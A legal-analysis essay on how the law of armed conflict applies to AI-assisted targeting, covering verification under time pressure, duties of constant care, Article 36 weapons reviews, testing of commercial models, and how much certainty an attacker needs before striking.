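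There is a serious military case for checking targets quickly. The ICRC itself includes urgency among the factors that may affect feasibility. Fighters in cities often move between homes, as Griffiths notes, so a target may leave while a force is still checking. Quéguiner accepts that when a target appears suddenly, the attacker may have to use a faster analysis based on criteria set beforehand, as long as it leaves room for practical precautions. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an earlier Human Rights Watch report that Quéguiner cites, there was too little time to estimate civilian harm precisely for targets that emerged suddenly, and the bombing was often disproportionate. According to the same report, the estimation process generally worked rather well for planned targets.

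Which checks are feasible depends largely on who created the time pressure. Suppose a truck with a rocket launcher appears and will probably fire within ten minutes. The enemy has set the deadline, so a half-hour check would be useless. Now suppose a program nominates 1,000 warehouses overnight, roughly the daily number of targets reported for the US campaign in Iran, and 20 reviewers have one eight-hour shift to clear them. That leaves less than ten minutes of review per warehouse. None of the warehouses is about to move, and time is short only because the force has decided to strike all of them today with so few reviewers.

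Spending half an hour checking each of the 1,000 nominated warehouses would take 500 staff-hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. A force with the aircraft and munitions to hit 1,000 targets in a day can presumably find 63 analysts. If it can't, it can strike fewer warehouses, or strike the most important ones first and leave the rest for the next day.

High volume can have military value, however. Destroying 1,000 depots at once might stop the enemy from moving its rockets, whereas spreading the strikes over a week would give it time to move them. Under Wolf's test, the commander may count this as a disadvantage of checking, but it has to be weighed against civilian lives and doesn't make checking impossible. The commander would have to explain what the force would lose by delaying a particular strike or group of strikes.

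Human Rights Watch's rule is partly circular. It denies an excuse to a party that fails to take "feasible precautions", but the dispute is over whether the precautions were feasible. To have any effect, the rule must mean that investigators should judge feasibility as if the party hadn't created the time pressure. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because every attacker chooses when to attack. Planning a surprise attack at dawn, for example, creates a deadline, but surprise isn't generally considered unlawful in itself.

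A more defensible test of feasibility would include what the force could have done before the pressure began. Griffiths makes feasibility depend on advance planning as well as the immediate situation. A force that spends three months preparing a surprise attack can use that time to check its target list, so it has a poor excuse for skipping checks on fixed targets in the opening hours. It has a better excuse for skipping them on a launcher first seen that morning. When both kinds of target arrive at once, reviewers can reserve the fast procedure for launchers and set aside fixed targets such as warehouses.

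Shortening a check may also make it worse. Dorsey and Bo list speed, cognitive bias and system error among the things that can distort human oversight. A reviewer with 20 seconds has little chance to notice that a satellite image is out of date, and even less chance to act on it.

### Whether a force that has AI must use it

AI can also reduce the time that checking takes. In the example of 100 nominations, suppose that a second program compares each building with a fresh satellite image and flags ten that have changed. Analysts spend half an hour on each of these, or five hours in all. Suppose also that the flagged buildings include a fifth of the wrong nominations, and that the analysts recognise them. If 20 of the 100 nominations are wrong, the analysts prevent four wrongful strikes, at an hour and a quarter each. If only one is wrong, the average time needed to prevent a wrongful strike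 falls from 100 hours to 25.

The flagging program finds far fewer errors than a check on all 100 buildings, so it can't replace the full check when one is feasible. But a commander who can't spare 50 hours may be able to spare five. Under Wolf's test, a commander who has such a tool can therefore be obliged to take a precaution that would otherwise have taken too much time.

Older legal materials support a duty to use the technology that a force already has. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must direct their forces to "use available technical means" to identify targets. Quéguiner argues that attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. Neither was writing about AI, but it would be odd to exclude a program that demonstrably reduces mistakes from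 this duty just because it uses machine learning.

Wolf treats the choice between human analysts and analysts with AI as itself a precaution. In the article's example, the AI method is faster but makes more mistakes, so the force may have to use the slower human method. Wolf adds that AI need not be less accurate. If analysts make fewer mistakes with a program than without one, the same reasoning would count against a force that did not use it.

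Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system that will be used in another. It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. A government that supported the moratorium could hardly argue that the law already requires its forces to use AI to choose targets. There is also a risk that armed forces will cite such a duty to justify systems they wanted for their speed.

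These are strong reasons against a duty to let AI nominate targets, but weaker ones against a duty to use it to raise doubts about targets that people or other programs have proposed. If the program wrongly flags a building, an analyst usually wastes half an hour. It can still do harm if reviewers start to assume that every unflagged building is safe to strike, so the force would have to add it to the existing checks without cutting any of them. The case for a duty to use it is good if that condition is met and there is decent evidence that the program works where the force is fighting.

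### Whether richer states owe more

If feasibility depends on what a force has, a rich force and a poor one can have different obligations under the same rule. India said during the negotiations that the rules don't require precautions beyond an attacker's capabilities. Griffiths likewise argues that the use of specialised drones by modern armed forces sets no binding precedent for states that lack them. A militia without drones may therefore have to check less than the US Air Force before attacking the same warehouse, though it is still not allowed to attack on mere suspicion.

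This is in slight tension with a central premise of the law of war, that the same rules bind both sides however unequal their power. Blum (2011), in *On a Differential Law of War*, asked whether the law should go further and hold the United States to stricter limits than its weaker enemies, drawing on trade and climate agreements in which a state's obligations can depend on its capabilities. According to *On a Differential Law of War: A Response* (2011), Blum concluded that the effect on human welfare would be indeterminate. Feasibility produces a more modest difference, since both sides have the same duty and only what they must do to fulfil it varies.

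Kimberley Trapp argues for a duty to develop information-gathering capabilities in proportion to a state's resources, which would make that difference larger. The argument is attractive because, if the law only requires forces to use what they have, a wealthy state can limit its duties by buying bombers and neglecting reconnaissance. The committee on the NATO bombing gives Trapp some support, because it held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence as well as use the available equipment.

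A commander's job of organising intelligence staff is quite different from a government's job of deciding what to buy. Quéguiner reads the verification rule as imposing no obligation to possess modern, sophisticated means of reconnaissance. Most procurement officials, like the engineer who chose a program's features, do not plan or decide upon an attack. Stricter duties for well-equipped forces seem unlikely to discourage states from buying better sensors, since armed forces mostly buy sensors to help win wars.

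On balance, the duty to use existing means is well established, but a general duty to acquire new ones is not. Trapp's argument is more persuasive when a state's own purchases create the need for more checking. A state that buys a program capable of nominating 1,000 targets a day needs enough people and information to check the nominations it intends to act on, though the purchase doesn't oblige it to buy better satellites. If it lacks the people or information, its commanders can act on fewer nominations.

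## The duty of constant care before and after a nomination

The duty to verify binds people who plan or decide upon an attack. By the time a nomination reaches them, engineers have trained the program, intelligence staff have updated its database or failed to, and someone has decided how many reviewers work the night shift. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of the Protocol may apply at that earlier stage, as may Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons.

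Constant care applies "in the conduct of military operations", a wider category than attacks. An attack is an act of violence against the enemy. Military operations also include troop movements, manoeuvres and anything else that armed forces do with a view to combat, according to the ICRC commentary that Quéguiner follows. A tank column passing through a market town on its way to the front isn't attacking anyone, so its commander has no target to verify but must still take care over the route. Staff who run a targeting program in wartime are also working with a view to combat, so their work should count as a military operation too.

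Noam Neuman, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, called the duty of constant care a "general and continuous obligation" in a personal contribution to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *The Additional Protocols 40 Years Later*. Commanders must keep in mind that their operations may harm civilians, and try to reduce that harm where feasible. Neuman adds that constant care doesn't by itself oblige them to put civilians ahead of reasonable military requirements.

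### Is constant care a separate obligation?

Many lawyers read Article 57(1) as a preamble. The ICRC commentary describes the paragraphs after it as the practical application of its principle, and the ICRC's study of customary law calls constant care a basic rule to which the specific precautions give "more content". On this reading, a force that verifies its targets, chooses suitable weapons, respects proportionality and gives warnings has taken constant care and has no further duty under Article 57(1). The title of Article 57, "Precautions in attack", also supports this reading.

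Quéguiner rejects this. The first paragraph of the article applies to military operations and the second only to attacks, so the first must be able to create obligations where the second doesn't apply. Otherwise its wider wording would have no effect. Quéguiner admits that this reading takes the first paragraph beyond the article's title, but doesn't think a title should be decisive.

The argument from the wording is good, and even "more content" suggests that the rule already has some. The argument establishes where the duty applies, but what the duty requires there is harder to determine. A force has clearly not taken constant care if it knows its database lists closed barracks as active, has the staff to correct it and leaves it alone for a year. Article 57(1) gives much less guidance on whether a force should update its database every three weeks or every six.

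Whether constant care is a separate duty often matters less after a strike. If an out-of-date entry leads to the bombing of a clinic, the verification rule already covers the planners who relied on that entry. A separate duty would still matter because a force could breach it before anyone died, and because it would extend beyond "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to the staff who maintain the data.

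### Preparing a program before it has a target

No article of the Protocol mentions testing software. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) base the legal argument for testing on the verification rule. A commander who relies on an AI system needs good reason to think that it performs as well as the law requires. They compare striking on its recommendation without such assurance to flipping a coin. Commanders may rely on other people's expertise instead of running the tests themselves, so in practice the state has to arrange the testing. Private suppliers aren't parties to the treaties, so they have no matching duty unless a contract imposes one.

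The tests must also resemble the conditions of use, since a proxy that works in one place may fail in another. Sari and Evans treat such a mismatch as a foreseeable weakness that the system's operators must address.

The duty to keep databases current has the firmest legal basis, at least once an attack is planned. Quéguiner argues that the verification rule requires information to be updated if time has passed since the planning, and that intelligence services are responsible for supplying unreliable information. For entries on objects that nobody currently plans to strike, the duty could rest only on the constant care rule, so it is open to dispute. If it exists, it falls on the state and the staff it puts in charge of the data. A force would be unwise to wait for an attack order before checking such entries, because there may be little time by then. An outdated entry reportedly contributed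 to the strike at Minab.

The requirement to train reviewers comes mostly from policy. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, requires those responsible for a system to work out how well each group that deals with it needs to understand it. Sari and Evans complain that the policy devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions legally obliges states to "respect and ensure respect" for them, but it does not specify what reviewers should be taught. The state therefore bears the main responsibility for training. A commander who knowingly gives the work to untrained reviewers will find it hard to rely on their approval.

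Training should cover what a program fails to detect as well as what it misidentifies. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) presents research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that biased AI could treat civilians as threats or fail to detect them. A reviewer can examine and reject a nomination that mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but a family that the program missed in the next room will not appear on the screen. Reviewers can only look for that family if somebody has told them that the program tends to miss people indoors.

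The main reason to record an AI system's known failure modes is that the commander has a legal duty to deal with foreseeable errors, even if the system gives no warning of them. Sari and Evans discuss a fictional case from a UK defence laboratory in which a commander orders an urgent strike on an AI system's recommendation. The system had used flawed data about civilian movements and gave no warning of its limits, and the strike did excessive harm. The laboratory suggests that the commander might have sought more intelligence after a warning. Sari and Evans agree that developers should build in such warnings, but insist that their absence doesn't reduce the commander's obligations. No treaty prescribes a log of known errors, but keeping one is a sensible way to meet the duty. The supplier often knows most about the errors, so the state should make disclosure a term of the contract.

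A log soon becomes misleading if nobody retests the program. Suppose a force keeps a file of 400 buildings whose use soldiers have confirmed on the ground. The program gets 20 of them wrong, mostly cold stores that it mistakes for ammunition depots. After an update from the supplier, it still gets 20 wrong, but now they are mostly schools with buses parked outside. The score is the same, but reviewers who have learned to suspect cold stores are now looking for the wrong mistake.

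A program can also get worse without an update, for instance if the enemy starts moving its rockets in bread vans. Sari and Evans therefore interpret the verification rule as requiring operators who rely on a system to verify targets to monitor its performance. This interpretation puts the duty on the force using the system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that the UK also promises, in its policy, a further weapons review after any change in a system's use or capability. That promise helps here only if a program that just gives advice needs a weapons review in the first place.

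### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Unlike most of the law of war, the article applies in peacetime, so it covers the years of development and buying for which the duty of constant care is poorly suited.

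Reviewers can restrict how a system is used, as well as approve or ban it. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist that confines the vehicle to the conditions it can handle. For the program that nominated the warehouse, they might forbid acting on images more than a week old. Buchan thinks reviewers of "Where's Daddy?", the Israeli program that reportedly tracked suspects to their homes, would have to warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate before each attack.

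The buyer must also carry out its own review. It can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state, partly because it may use the product in ways the seller never considered.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software falls under the article. Buchan uses a common definition of "means of warfare" as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Lavender, Habsora and "Where's Daddy?" meet this definition because they help operators find people and buildings to attack, even though humans make the final decisions. Programs that map terrain or help pilots navigate don't meet it.

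Sari and Evans reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a different provision, Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires precautions in the choice of "means and methods of attack". They argue that software that only advises a commander is neither a means nor a method. It doesn't make a weapon work or determine how the weapon reaches its target, any more than the computer on which an officer prepares slides for a targeting board does. In their view, a system could be a method of attack if its nominations were struck without any further decision.

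Both positions could be right, since "warfare" is broader than "attack" and the provisions serve different purposes. Article 57 governs choices such as whether to use a smaller bomb. Article 36 is meant to keep a force from fielding technology it can't use lawfully, and a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day seems to need that review more than many new rifles do. Buchan's definition is too broad at its outer limit, however. One version that Buchan quotes would require a review of any surveillance system that processes information used in targeting, which might include a staff officer's spreadsheet. Limiting the duty to software that itself proposes or ranks targets would avoid most of this problem.

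The argument makes little practical difference for American systems. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, does so as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Israel has praised legal reviews without accepting that they are obligatory. Buchan also doubts that Article 36 is customary law, because fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, a small fraction of those that have joined the Protocol. Buchan argues instead that the duty to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, which binds everyone, requires some review before a force fields a new system. The inference is reasonable, but a government that denies Article 36 is customary law is unlikely to accept much of the same obligation on another legal basis.

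Even states that accept the article disagree about how often to repeat a review. Australian guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons over a system's whole life, while Buchan thinks only a material change calls for a new one. Turning defensive cyber software into a program that attacks the enemy's network would be material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't. This distinction doesn't suit software updates well, because an update can change which buildings a program picks without changing its function. Lawyers can't redo a full review every month, but a force can rerun the program on its 400 buildings after every update and call the lawyers back if the pattern of mistakes has changed.

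### Testing a model that someone else built

Much of the software now reaches armed forces as a finished product. Sari and Evans describe companies that develop military AI with private money and then offer it to governments, so the companies make the important design choices before any state lawyer sees the system. No general rule requires these companies to build systems that armed forces could use lawfully. Sari and Evans worry that the Ministry of Defence will have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that may not comply with the law. They want the ministry to set out detailed legal expectations for industry much earlier.

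General-purpose language models make the problem harder. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey write in Opinio Juris that US forces used such models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. They argue that developers' own tests reveal little about this use. Developers mostly test their models to compare them with competitors' or to demonstrate capabilities in controlled settings. The tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. Developers' tests also don't adequately cover the risk that tired officers will defer to a fluent answer, which Shoker and Dorsey think is greater because developers optimise many models to keep users engaged.

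One proposed remedy is to test the whole system: the model, its data and interface, the people using it, the chain of command and the pace of work. A force can do much of this without access to the supplier's trade secrets. It can run the model on past cases where the correct answers are known. It can also plant false nominations in an exercise and count how many reviewers catch when they have ten minutes for each nomination, then when they have one. How far these results justify confidence in a particular target is a separate question.

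A force can't easily learn from outside why the model succeeds. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record of telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". Armies also trust good analysts on their record without being able to fully explain their judgement, but that judgement doesn't change overnight because a company has released a new version. A force that buys a commercial model should at least be able to keep a tested version in service and insist on notice before any change.

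Shoker and Dorsey also want states to prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law, and to let the public examine the evidence. Their proposal goes beyond Article 36, which requires its parties to reach a determination that they usually make in secret, and beyond the verification rule, which requires feasible precautions but not published proof. The case for more openness is still strong, because the US government has been cutting the staff best placed to do such work. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon's report on the centre also says that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, but as Shoker and Dorsey point out, saving time doesn't guarantee accuracy.

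### After the commander approves a target

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend even an approved attack once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, so instructions given in advance are never final. Quéguiner thinks this provision matters because the people who plan attacks in modern wars are often not the people who carry them out.

A case from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia illustrates how the duty applies to planners. On 14 April, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces didn't usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. The convoy turned out to include civilian vehicles as well as military ones, and NATO called off the attacks. Quéguiner approves of the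 pause but notes that the planners might still be responsible for not having doubted the target before the first attack.

Crews have the same duty when they see something the planners didn't know about. If they find a protective emblem such as a red crescent on what is supposed to be a command post, they must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation. If no confirmation comes, the attack stays suspended.

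Proportionality is harder for a pilot or tank driver to judge than for the planners. An army may need to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an advance, and a driver told to fire at one of them can't weigh the whole plan. Some lawyers conclude that the driver should trust the planners. Quéguiner disagrees, at least where the driver sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge, and argues that the driver must then pause to let them leave or ask for the order to be confirmed given their presence.

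AI systems make it harder to say when something "becomes apparent". Suppose a program is still monitoring the warehouse after the commander has approved the strike, and it detects that the lorries have gone and buses have arrived. It sends an alert to a queue that nobody will read until morning, and the aircraft takes off at midnight. The crew can't cancel the strike because of a change they don't know about, and arguably nothing has become apparent to anyone. The duty of constant care is useful here because it applies to how the force set up the system. If the force can get a nomination to a commander in minutes, it should also be able to get a warning to a pilot.

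### A target list approved three weeks earlier

Suppose a commander approves 60 targets on 1 June for strikes on 22 June: 20 bunkers, 30 warehouses and 10 houses where senior fighters have stayed. The newest information in the files dates from 24 May. On the day of the attack, the fact that this information is 29 days old matters more than the fact that the approval is 21 days old.

Neuman advises commanders to ask whether the passage of time has made the old assessment less reasonable. If the enemy spent years building a bunker and there is no reason to think it has been abandoned, the assessment might hold for months or even years. A report that a fighter was in a particular house several days ago needs to be checked again before an attack. After four weeks, it is hardly evidence that he is still there. Warehouses fall somewhere in between because their use can change more easily than a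 bunker's, and a few lorries can empty one in an afternoon. Neuman also advises commanders to consider how likely the original classification was to be wrong and how many civilians would be in danger if it was.

Comparing a new satellite image of each warehouse with the old one might take half an hour, or 15 hours for all 30. Watching each house by drone for two hours would take 20 hours of flying, which two drones could do in ten. This is a reasonable amount of work for a force that has had three weeks. But checks made on 2 June would themselves be out of date by 22 June, so most of the work has to happen in the last day or two, when everyone is busiest. The force can plan for that by reserving two analysts and two drones.

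Suppose that the supplier updated the program on 10 June and that the new version no longer nominates four of the warehouses. This is a good reason to check those four first, though it doesn't prove that they are civilian, because the new version may be wrong. The other 26 nominations gain little support if the new version used the same images of 24 May.

On 21 June, new images show 27 warehouses apparently unchanged and two with no vehicles or guards. The last one has swings in the yard and families queuing at the door. The commander should cancel the strike on that warehouse and suspend the strikes on the two quiet ones until someone finds out whether the rockets are still inside. Drones find fighters at six of the houses. The other four come off the list because the only remaining evidence against them is a month-old sighting.

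If nobody had ordered new images, the force would have bombed the families based on a file that may have been accurate on 24 May. The pilot had no reason to doubt the order and probably would not have broken the rule, but the planners would have, because they had three weeks to arrange half an hour's work.

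## How certain an attacker must be

Nobody had looked inside the 27 warehouses that seemed unchanged in the new images. The planners inferred that the rockets were still there, and they may have been wrong about a few of the buildings. Attackers nearly always act on inferences like this. They need to know how much doubt the law allows after they have made every feasible check.

### The rules on doubt

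Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that the enemy is not.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, point out in a Lieber Institute article that the rule on objects leaves out communication facilities and means of transport, which often serve both civilians and armies. The rule also covers only doubt about how the enemy is using an object now, not doubt about whether its location or intended future use makes it a military objective. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, nevertheless consider it self-evident that doubt can rule out an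 attack on other objects too. That seems right, since attackers have to verify every target, whatever it is normally used for.

Read literally, both rules forbid an attack whenever there is any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this reading would contradict state practice for as long as the principle of distinction has existed. The rules must therefore allow an attack despite some doubt, but the Protocol never states how much.

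The delegates who negotiated the presumption of civilian status considered more specific wording. Australia proposed that a person count as a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the UK preferred to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal. It also did not adopt an exception for buildings on the front line, although its rapporteur warned against drafting a rule that armies were unlikely to obey.

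Lawyers also disagree about the words the delegates chose. The Protocol requires attackers, when in doubt, to "consider" a person a civilian but to "presume" that a house is in civilian use. Nasu and Watts think "consider" is less legalistic and means that soldiers must judge honestly on the information they have. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in the conference, wrote in their commentary that the two words mean the same thing. Neither reading specifies how confident an attacker must be.

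It is unclear whether these rules bind states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Iran. Nasu and Watts call the rules' customary status unsettled, and the ICRC's study of customary law contains no separate rule on doubt. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepts the presumption as customary for people, but its experts couldn't agree on whether it is customary for objects.

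### The competing standards

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol sets the strictest standard, requiring attackers to call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt". Sari reports that lawyers have widely rejected this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. An army fighting insurgents who live among civilians will have a slight doubt about almost everyone. The criticism is a little unfair, though, because requiring attackers to ask for more information is much less drastic than forbidding the attack. The passage leaves open what they should do when there is nothing more to find out.

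The UK manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". It adds that this doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops or to preserve the military situation, so military needs partly determine which doubts are substantial. Norway's manual allows an attack only if it is "more likely than not" that the person or object is a lawful target. France and Spain both use the phrase "reasonable certainty". The Spanish manual describes moving from doubt, which calls for more information, to this certainty (*certeza razonable*).

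In *Targeted Killings*, the Israeli Supreme Court required "well based" and "most thoroughly verified" information before the army treats a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities, and it placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. These phrases describe how good the evidence must be but do not set a required probability.

The American position has changed the most. From 2015 until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said there was no presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption would demand more certainty than is realistic in war and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The July 2023 revision reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. This presumption is the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement.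 A footnote adds that it doesn't bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat.

Nasu and Watts complain that the new presumption is broader than the Protocol's because it applies even where there is no doubt. In practice, it may change little. The Manual doesn't specify how strongly the information must "indicate" a military objective, and the U.S. Department of Defense affirmed in its announcement that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The Army's legal deskbook, quoted in a Lawfare analysis of the revision, applied a single test to all targets, requiring good faith based on the available information and no reliance on hypothetical or speculative considerations. The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the Manual again since July 2023, and Sari's 2026 paper still cites that edition.

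### A building that is 80% likely to be a command post

Suppose a force suspects that a house in a town is an enemy command post. Analysts have intercepted military radio traffic from the street and seen officers come and go. All the evidence together makes it 80% likely that they are right. If the force struck 100 houses on equally good evidence, it would hit about 80 command posts and 20 houses that were something else. (A program that gives the house a score of 80 has not necessarily shown this.)

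The duty to verify requires an attacker to make every feasible check, no matter how likely it is that a house is a command post.

| Source | Standard | Can the attack proceed at 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Seek more information even on "slight doubt" | No answer once there is nothing more to learn |
| UK manual | Civilian status in cases of "substantial doubt" | No clear answer |
| Norwegian manual | "More likely than not" | Yes, in principle |
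| French and Spanish manuals | "Reasonable certainty" | Probably not |
| US manual | Good-faith judgement that the information indicates a military objective | Yes |
| Israeli Supreme Court | "Most thoroughly verified" information | Depends on how good the checking was |

Norway's standard is the easiest to apply, since 80% is well above half. But according to Nasu and Watts, a commander following the Norwegian manual also weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, so one who would lose nothing by waiting might still have to wait. The American standard permits the attack because intercepted radio traffic is much more than speculation, and a commander who honestly concluded that the house was a command post would have acted in good faith.

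A one-in-five chance of bombing the wrong house is hard to describe as reasonable certainty, but neither France nor Spain gives a number, and an officer could argue that 80% is as much certainty as war usually allows. Under the UK manual, the question is whether a 20% doubt is substantial. Most people would probably think so if a family might be living there, but a commander whose troops were under fire directed from the house could rely on the exception for protecting troops. The UK passage refers to individuals, so applying it to a house extends it.

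The Israeli judgment was also about people. If it were applied to the house by analogy, the source of the 80% would matter. That figure might come from a single tip by an informant who is right four times out of five, or from a week of surveillance that left one question open, but only the surveillance looks like thorough verification.

Even where a standard allows the attack, the expected harm to the neighbours must still pass the proportionality test.

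### Why positive identification is mostly policy

If "reasonable certainty" were the law everywhere, attacking the house would probably be illegal. The phrase appears in many military documents because it is part of the usual definition of positive identification. The French manual's wording closely matches NATO's.

US forces adopted positive identification at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq as a practical way for ground troops to apply the principle of distinction. Schmitt and Schauss, who have both taught rules of engagement to American and allied forces, argue that the term has caused confusion. Commanders often write it into rules of engagement, the orders that control when troops may use force, to demand more than the law does. A state that restrains its troops to keep local support or avoid hitting its allies doesn't thereby show that it believes the law requires this.

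In 2013, the Obama administration adopted a rule stricter than the law for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The second condition can't be a legal minimum, because the rule of proportionality allows some incidental harm to civilians.

Governments can also loosen their policies without any change in the law, so a commander who follows the looser policy may still act unlawfully. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. According to current and former national security personnel, it also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

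Policy is still evidence of what a force can do. If crews routinely reached near certainty under the old rules, their successors with the same drones will struggle to argue that similar checks are not feasible. The Spanish manual is better evidence of a legal view than most rules of engagement, because it ties reasonable certainty to whether an object may be characterised as a military objective. But the practice of one or two states is far from enough to establish a customary rule.

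### Thresholds that move with the stakes

Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misconceived because the certainty an attacker needs depends on both the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. Suppose two buildings are each 80% likely to be military. One is an isolated shed that may hold a rocket launcher about to fire on a city, and the other is an apartment block that may contain an army pay office. Most people would want to treat them differently, but a fixed threshold of 75% would allow the force to treat both as military objectives, and one of 85% would protect both.

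In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the ICRC also accepted that the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. It says attackers should consider the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to their own forces or to protected people and objects.

Schmitt and Schauss express the idea as an inequality. An attack becomes lawful, as far as uncertainty about the target's status is concerned, when

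value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect the attacker wants depends on the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the strike will destroy it, and how closely its destruction is linked to that effect. The probability of unintended harm depends on the chance of misidentification and the chance that the strike will cause the harm.

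For the suspected command post, suppose that the bomb will certainly destroy the house and that losing a command post will certainly disrupt the enemy. Let *p* be the probability that the house is one, *E* the value of disrupting the enemy and *H* the weight of the harm if the house is civilian. The condition becomes

*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

At 80% certainty, the attack passes if *H* is less than four times *E*. If losing the post has only an even chance of disrupting the enemy, perhaps because a deputy could quickly take over elsewhere, the limit falls to twice *E*. Rearranging the condition shows that the attacker's certainty, *p*, must be greater than *H* / (*H* + *E*). If the possible harm and the benefit have equal weight, the threshold is 50%. If the harm weighs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%.

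Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply their formulae mechanically, since nobody can put a number on the value of disrupting an enemy headquarters. The formulae are meant to show which considerations must be weighed against each other. They do this well, but they can also permit attacks on targets that are probably civilian. If the benefit weighs four times as much as the harm, the threshold falls to 20%, and the force may bomb a house that is four times as likely to be civilian as military. Schmitt and Schauss accept that attackers may not act on speculation, but that rule doesn't prohibit this attack, because careful analysts with solid evidence can arrive at a probability of 20%.

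Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, proposes that the certainty required for an attack should rise in steps depending on the target. According to Schmitt and Schauss, he borrows from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which the police need stronger grounds for a more intrusive search. Attacking enemy soldiers or military equipment would require only reasonable suspicion. Attacking an object normally in civilian use would require probable cause. Attacking a civilian suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the suspicion is more likely true than not. Attacking unconventional targets far from any active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof.

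Steps are easier for a soldier to remember than a formula, and they don't depend on anyone's estimate of a particular target's value. But their order is odd, because Corn asks for less evidence about a house than about one civilian, even though a mistake about the house could kill everyone inside. The suspected command post would need only probable cause, which 80% easily satisfies.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects the "Balancing Approach", under which how certain soldiers must be, and how much risk they must accept, depend on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Haque's alternative, which covers people but not objects, requires at minimum that a soldier reasonably believe the target is a combatant. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. The second condition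 could distinguish the informant's single tip from the week of surveillance, even though both produced a figure of 80%.

Above the minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on the stakes. If a soldier sees three armed men who pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before he shoots. He needs only reasonable confidence if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and only reasonable belief if they seem about to attack substantially more. The required certainty rises quickly as the threat shrinks, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one.

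Giving mistaken killing extra weight in the inequality raises the certainty an attacker needs. Haque offers no number, so suppose it counts three times as much. When *E* and *H* are equal, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. When *E* is half of *H*, it rises from 67% to 86%, so an 80% probability is no longer enough. When *E* is four times *H*, the weighted threshold is only 43%, but Haque's minimum would still rule out an attack at that probability.

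*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's reasonable belief standard with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because judging attackers by their beliefs is awkward in theory and in practice. It also rejects the extra weight above the minimum, because applying the difference between killing and letting die at that stage would count it twice, and the difference would matter little anyway where soldiers have special duties to protect their comrades. Even under this more permissive theory, a soldier may not attack someone who is probably a civilian.

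### Whether military advantage can reduce civilian protection

A sliding threshold requires less certainty when a target seems more valuable, so it lets an attacker accept a greater risk of killing civilians by mistake. Civilians in a house would have less protection because an enemy general, rather than a corporal, might be there, even though they have done nothing to lose it. Under the principle of distinction, no military advantage can justify deliberately attacking civilians.

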